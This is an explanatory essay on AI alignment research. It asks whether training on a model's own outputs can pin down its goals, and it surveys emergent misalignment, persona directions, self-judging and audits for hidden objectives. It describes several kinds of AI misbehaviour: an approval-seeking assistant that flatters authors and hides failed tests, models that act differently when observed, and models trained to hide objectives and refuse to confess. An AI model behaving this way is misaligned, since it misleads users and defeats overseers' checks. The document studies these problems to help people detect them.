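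The size of the effect in a deployed assistant is uncertain. Hint tests use planted cues with a known effect, and the formula guarantees that training pushes on the reasoning only when some kinds of reasoning earn more reward than others. A developer training the assistant on its reviews could measure the effect by saving its reasoning about a fixed set of stories before training and checking whether the same faults appear in its reasoning afterwards. If the reviews have become kinder and the faults no longer appear in the reasoning, the relearning test could show whether the assistant can still find them.

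## Latent goals

Suppose the relearning test shows that the assistant can still find a story's faults, although its reviews no longer mention them. It might leave them out to win the author's approval or just out of a habit of writing kindly, and we can't tell which from additional kind reviews.

### Goals, traits, instructions and stated values

Saying that the assistant has a latent goal, such as winning approval, means that it makes the choices an approval-seeking agent with the same knowledge would make, even in situations absent from its training and tests. It doesn't imply that the assistant feels anything.

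A trait is a consistent manner, such as being warm with everyone, whereas a goal can lead to different behaviour with different people. An assistant that seeks approval praises a proud author's story but criticises the story of an author who says that flattery disgusts them, because it is trying to win approval from both.

Following an instruction can look like having a goal while the instruction is in the context. If an assistant is candid only because it was told to "be candid", it stops being candid when that instruction is replaced with "be encouraging". A goal of being candid would outlast the instruction and affect how the assistant handles instructions that conflict with it.

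A model's stated values are text the model writes about itself. An assistant that seeks accuracy would say it values honesty, and so would one that seeks approval, because people approve of that answer.

### Two goals behind the same reviews

The underdetermination argument concludes that a signal computed from outputs cannot select a goal. It has four steps:

1. An own-output signal depends on the weights only through the output probabilities on the texts used in training.
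2. If two goals lead to the same probabilities on those texts, the signal is the same for both.
3. Such pairs of goals exist.
4. So the signal alone cannot determine which of the two the model has.

A test of the third step compares two assistants, one that wants its reviews to be accurate and one that wants its readers' approval. The developer puts "be candid" before every story shown to the self-teacher. The approval-seeking assistant infers from this that the reader wants candour, so it criticises the story as freely as the accuracy-seeking one does, and the two self-teachers provide the same target.

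The student is then trained to write candid reviews without the instruction. An approval-seeking student can learn to do this and keep its goal if training changes its predictions about what readers like. Once it predicts that authors will welcome criticism, its reviews match the target and the loss stops changing it. It might still tell the proud programmer that the failed tests were nothing to worry about.

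The developer could add stories by authors who plainly hope for praise and train the student to criticise those too. That would count against the goal of seeking the author's approval, but not against the goal of seeking the approval of whoever checks the reviews. One can always construct another rival goal that matches the intended one on the training texts but differs elsewhere. Many such rivals are so contrived that no real network would learn them. The argument shows only that something other than the signal has to rule them out.

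Two models with the same outputs receive the same training signal, but that signal can change their weights differently, as it did in the network with two weights. Training as a whole may therefore favour one goal even though the signal alone doesn't.

### Rewards that fit the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove how much of the reward function the behaviour leaves undetermined. In their setting, an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′, and its reward can depend on all three. Even an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state, and knows that better actions are exponentially more likely, cannot detect two kinds of change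 to the reward, because they don't affect the behaviour.

One is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole path, these additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, so no choice changes.

The other is redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose an accuracy-seeking assistant gets a reward of 1 for a candid review and 0.8 for a flattering one, whatever the author's reaction. An approval-seeking assistant gets 2 if the author thanks it and 0 otherwise. In training, authors give thanks for 50% of candid reviews and 40% of flattering ones, so the two assistants get the same average reward for each kind of review. Elsewhere, authors give thanks for 10% of candid reviews and 90% of flattering ones,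 so the approval-seeking assistant gets more reward on average for flattery.

| Situation and goal | Average reward for candour | Average reward for praise | Probability of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, accuracy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Training, approval | 1.0 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Elsewhere, accuracy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Elsewhere, approval | 0.2 | 1.8 | Almost 0% |

The last column assumes each choice's probability is proportional to exp(10 × its average reward). The two assistants have identical output distributions in training, so even unlimited samples from training could not distinguish them.

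Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever actions have different consequences in a new environment, some reward function fits all the original behaviour and gives any average rewards we choose in the new one. Even more reward functions fit if the agent always takes the best action, because the observer can no longer tell how much the agent prefers it.

These results assume a small, fully described world, unlimited data and a known rule that connects rewards to choices. The result about new environments also needs rewards that depend on what happens after the action. Nobody has shown that a language model maximises a reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same best behaviour.

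The theory also suggests a way to tell the two goals in the table apart, which is to collect a single set of observations from the second situation. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that narrows down the reward in this way, using demonstrations from several environments.

### What a finite test can establish

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a similar argument about tests of language models, without assuming that a model maximises anything. A "hypothesis" is any full account of how the model behaves in every possible interaction. The theorem has three assumptions:

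- The evaluator observes a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour may depend on cues that are correlated with being tested.
- At least two hypotheses agree on everything the test covers and differ elsewhere.

The test can't distinguish the two hypotheses because every possible result is equally likely under both. This follows from multiplying the probabilities of the model's actions along each interaction, which are assumed to be equal under both hypotheses.

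The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The cues make that assumption easier to satisfy, but the proof doesn't need them. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the unwanted kind of model.

A second result is more informative. Let I be the information, in natural-log units, that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test or in ordinary use, with both equally likely. Then the frequency of any action can differ between the two by at most

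√(2I)

With I = 0.005, the limit is ten percentage points, but if the inputs reveal the situation perfectly, I is 0.69 and the limit exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Story reviews and failed software tests are very easy to tell apart, so the bound could reassure a developer about new stories that resemble the training stories, but not about the programmer.

### Broad change after narrow training

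Underdetermination would matter less in practice if training reliably led to some ways of generalising rather than others. The best evidence that it does is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. In the original example, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended this to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. For each of eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour, while the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly,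 a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

In this experiment, GPT-4o wrote the training answers itself when told to be wrong, then learned to write them without being told. This is context distillation on sampled text. The researchers similarly suggest that such training might be "distilling misalignment" from the prompt. Training a model on its own outputs about a narrow subject can therefore change its behaviour far outside that subject.

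They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers, but the training signal came from a separate grader that rewarded inaccurate ones. This too caused broad misbehaviour. A single score per answer contains much less information than a full set of bad answers, which suggests that broad misbehaviour was already easy for the model to reach. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

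In theory, a model could learn to give bad car advice and change nothing else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule on one narrow task. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Their search was limited, but it suggests that the narrow solution is hard to reach by ordinary training.

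A new goal of doing harm fits the details of the result poorly, because a model with that goal should do harm wherever it has the opportunity. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers to one kind of request in one subject, then tested them on other combinations of request and subject. Misbehaviour spread easily from medicine to finance or sport, but less easily from giving advice to writing summaries. Opportunity could explain some of the difference, since a summary leaves less room for a harmful but coherent answer, and prompts with more room did produce more misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models trained on thirteen datasets and finds that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in different ways. Both studies used prepared datasets, not each model's own outputs.

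Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training tasks. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward gaming, the resulting model outperformed one trained with equal computation. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in other areas. Although the model wrote the answers, the reward measured traits that researchers had chosen, so the training signal did not come from the model's outputs alone here either.

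This is a reason to hope that making the flattering assistant candid about stories would also make it somewhat more honest about code. But the trait that spreads could be a general habit of frankness rather than an aim, and such a habit would improve many of the same benchmarks.

### Persona directions

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why the bad advice spread. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. The search had three stages:

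1. Compare each feature's average activity before and after the harmful training, and keep 1,000 candidates that had increased.
2. Add each candidate's direction to the original model's activations and check whether the model starts to misbehave.
3. Subtract the direction from the misaligned models and check whether they improve.

Ten features remained. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Its change in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. The feature was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misbehaviour test. Misbehaviour appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

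One hypothesis is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. On this account, training on bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because this makes all of those answers more likely at once and so lowers the loss. It also strengthens the character's other habits.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the untouched model on the same responses twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The differences from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than random directions would.

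| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

Removing or adding random directions had no such effect. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the 0.0% doesn't show that the model could have learned it without misbehaving more broadly. The training text was a published set of bad advice, not Qwen's own output. Nadaf also trained the model on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. The teaching version caused at least as much misbehaviour, whereas the usual finding is that it causes less.

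Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a persona direction between two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that shared only their pretraining. The recipient, which had no harmful training text of its own, gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time. They also found that whether harmful training uses the direction depends on the fine-tuning method.

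A direction that causes misbehaviour is not necessarily a goal. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona led it to recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less factually accurate, though an agent trying to harm its users would also have reason to mislead them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction from the average difference between 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, and warns that this direction may partly encode the answers' content or style. Nadaf avoids the content problem by using identical responses, and most of the shared persona directions lay outside a matched set of style directions.

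The change may also be shallow. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues reduced its misbehaviour to 0.1% with 35 small training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% with the same number on correct health advice. The health advice removed almost all of the broad misbehaviour, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens a feature for explaining and advising, and that restoring this feature brought the misbehaviour score below 1%.

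Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt that recovery is so easy in *An Emergent Mirage*. In their experiments, misalignment and recovery both depended heavily on superficial features of the data, and most of the apparent speed of recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Internal signs of a sudden change also didn't consistently match behaviour. A developer who sees flattery vanish after a few dozen candid reviews should check whether those reviews were also shorter.

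### Hypothetical cases

Goals that lead to the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour in other situations, so a developer can try to include more of those situations in training. The forum post *broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on generated scenarios about decisions that a chatbot rarely faces, such as whether to evade human control or change its own goals. It compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. If the training examples have three and five tines, the network may well recognise a fork with four but could fail on one with two or six. The post recommends adding such edge cases and varying irrelevant details, so that the network learns which differences matter.

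This fits the theory, in which each new environment can rule out some reward functions. It also suits own-output signals, since the developer of the flattering assistant could write a thousand scenes with failed tests, worried patients and proud authors, and have a self-teacher with an instruction supply the honest answers. The results from the advice dataset in *Teaching Claude Why* are encouraging, because discussing users' dilemmas changed how the model acted in quite different situations.

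The post acknowledges two limits of its proposal. A model may represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can tell, and training could strengthen the wrong one. If most of a model's training rewards one aim and a few scenarios teach it to profess another, a capable model that reasons about its goals might also conclude that the scenarios were mistaken. Commenters add that unusual scenarios may look like tests, and researchers have found that some models behave differently when they appear to be observed.

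An answer to a hypothetical question may also show only the values the assistant claims to have. If the developer asks, "What would you tell the programmer?", an approval-seeking assistant has good reason to answer, "The truth." A scene in which the assistant must write the report is a better test, though the scene is still fictional.

### A judge with the same values

Another worry is that if the assistant scores its own answers, it may judge them by the values it already has, and training would then strengthen those values.

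Let u(y) be the score that the model gives answer y. As with majority voting, the best new policy under a KL penalty of weight β is

π\*(y) ∝ π(y) exp(u(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π as a prior belief and the exponential as evidence that updates it. In self-judging, the evidence is the model's own opinion. Writing λ for 1/β and differentiating the average score gives

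d/dλ E[u] = Var(u)

Variance is never negative, so stronger training always raises the average score the judge gives, unless all of the model's answers get the same score.

Suppose the flattering assistant opens with praise 90% of the time. An approval-minded judge gives praise 1 and criticism 0, and an accuracy-minded judge does the opposite. With β = 1, and with the updated model as the starting point for each new round, the probability of praise changes as follows:

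| Rounds | Approval-minded judge | Accuracy-minded judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 96% | 77% |
| 2 | 99% | 55% |
| 3 | 99% | 31% |

It is mathematically certain that answers with high scores become more common, but this is a result about behaviour and does not show that an internal goal grows stronger. It also does not explain where u comes from. The shared-judge argument requires the further assumption that the goal behind the answers also determines the verdicts.

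That premise can fail, because a model may follow a principle less well than it endorses it, as the assistant that gave the wifi advice did. If flattery is likewise only a writing habit, having the assistant judge its own answers could correct it. If the assistant flatters because it seeks approval, its verdict depends on which answer it expects the verdict's reader to prefer. Under a principle that requires accuracy, it would then give accurate verdicts, but it would do so to gain approval.

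*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each wrote candidate answers, scored them on the criteria and ranked them overall in light of the constitution. The researchers then estimated how much weight each criterion had in the rankings.

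The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy had a positive weight in the rankings Gemma made after reading it. The weight was near zero in Qwen's rankings and negative in GPT-OSS's. A positive weight among 89 overlapping criteria is only indirect evidence of a preference, but it matches the shared-judge argument's prediction for a judge that shares the writer's weakness.

Gemma could still help correct the problem. To score sycophancy, the model compared its answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. The researchers gave this score a negative weight and fine-tuned each model on its best answers under the new total. Each model then rated identical texts after the user had said they liked or disliked them. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for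 arguments.

The answers and scores all came from the model in training, so the signal came almost entirely from the model's own outputs, with some added text. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, drafted the criteria, and people decided to penalise sycophancy. The experiment suggests that if a judge may be biased, it is safer to ask it narrow questions than to ask which review is better overall. A developer could ask, for example, whether the review changed when mention of the author's pride was removed from the prompt, and let a person decide how much each answer counts. This still depends on the model answering the narrow questions honestly.

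### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether hidden goals are detectable by training them into a model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game in which a model had learned 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, such as that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to hide this. Several teams tried to work out what it was hiding, and some failed even after tens of hours.

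Kocher and colleagues then examined a public copy of the experiment, built on Llama 3.3 70B, using only output logits. They ran the model and its original version on ordinary web text and computed, for each possible next token v after a text x,

Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the original

They recorded the tokens with the largest increases at each position and counted how often each appeared. The most frequent included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language in another of the claims) and several versions of "AI". The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, and Spanish text revealed another claim, about colour words.

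The underdetermination argument applies only when two models have the same output distribution on the texts considered. Concealment training made the model's answers look normal, but traces remained among tokens it would rarely produce. A developer with full logits can therefore learn much more than a reader of sampled answers. However, the tokens reveal topics without identifying the model's aim, since an assistant that seeks approval and one that seeks accuracy might both give higher logits to words about readers and reviews.

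In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated investigator could find hidden behaviours. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model with one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. The training data was either 40,000 documents describing the behaviour or 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in total. None of this training used the model's own output distribution, since another model wrote the demonstrations and the documents were synthetic.

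The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations did less well, and steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

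The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped only modestly on models trained on demonstrations, and its advantage largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. Training a model on its own outputs is mostly like training on demonstrations, since the model learns from examples of its answers rather than descriptions of itself. If the same pattern holds, an unintended goal acquired this way could be among the harder ones to find.

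The researchers in these audits also knew the right answer, which the assistant's developer does not. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, are closer to traits than to goals, and an investigator can correctly report that a model flatters people without discovering why. To tell whether the assistant is pursuing approval or accuracy, the developer needs situations in which the two aims lead to different actions, and has to keep some of those situations out of training to use as a test.
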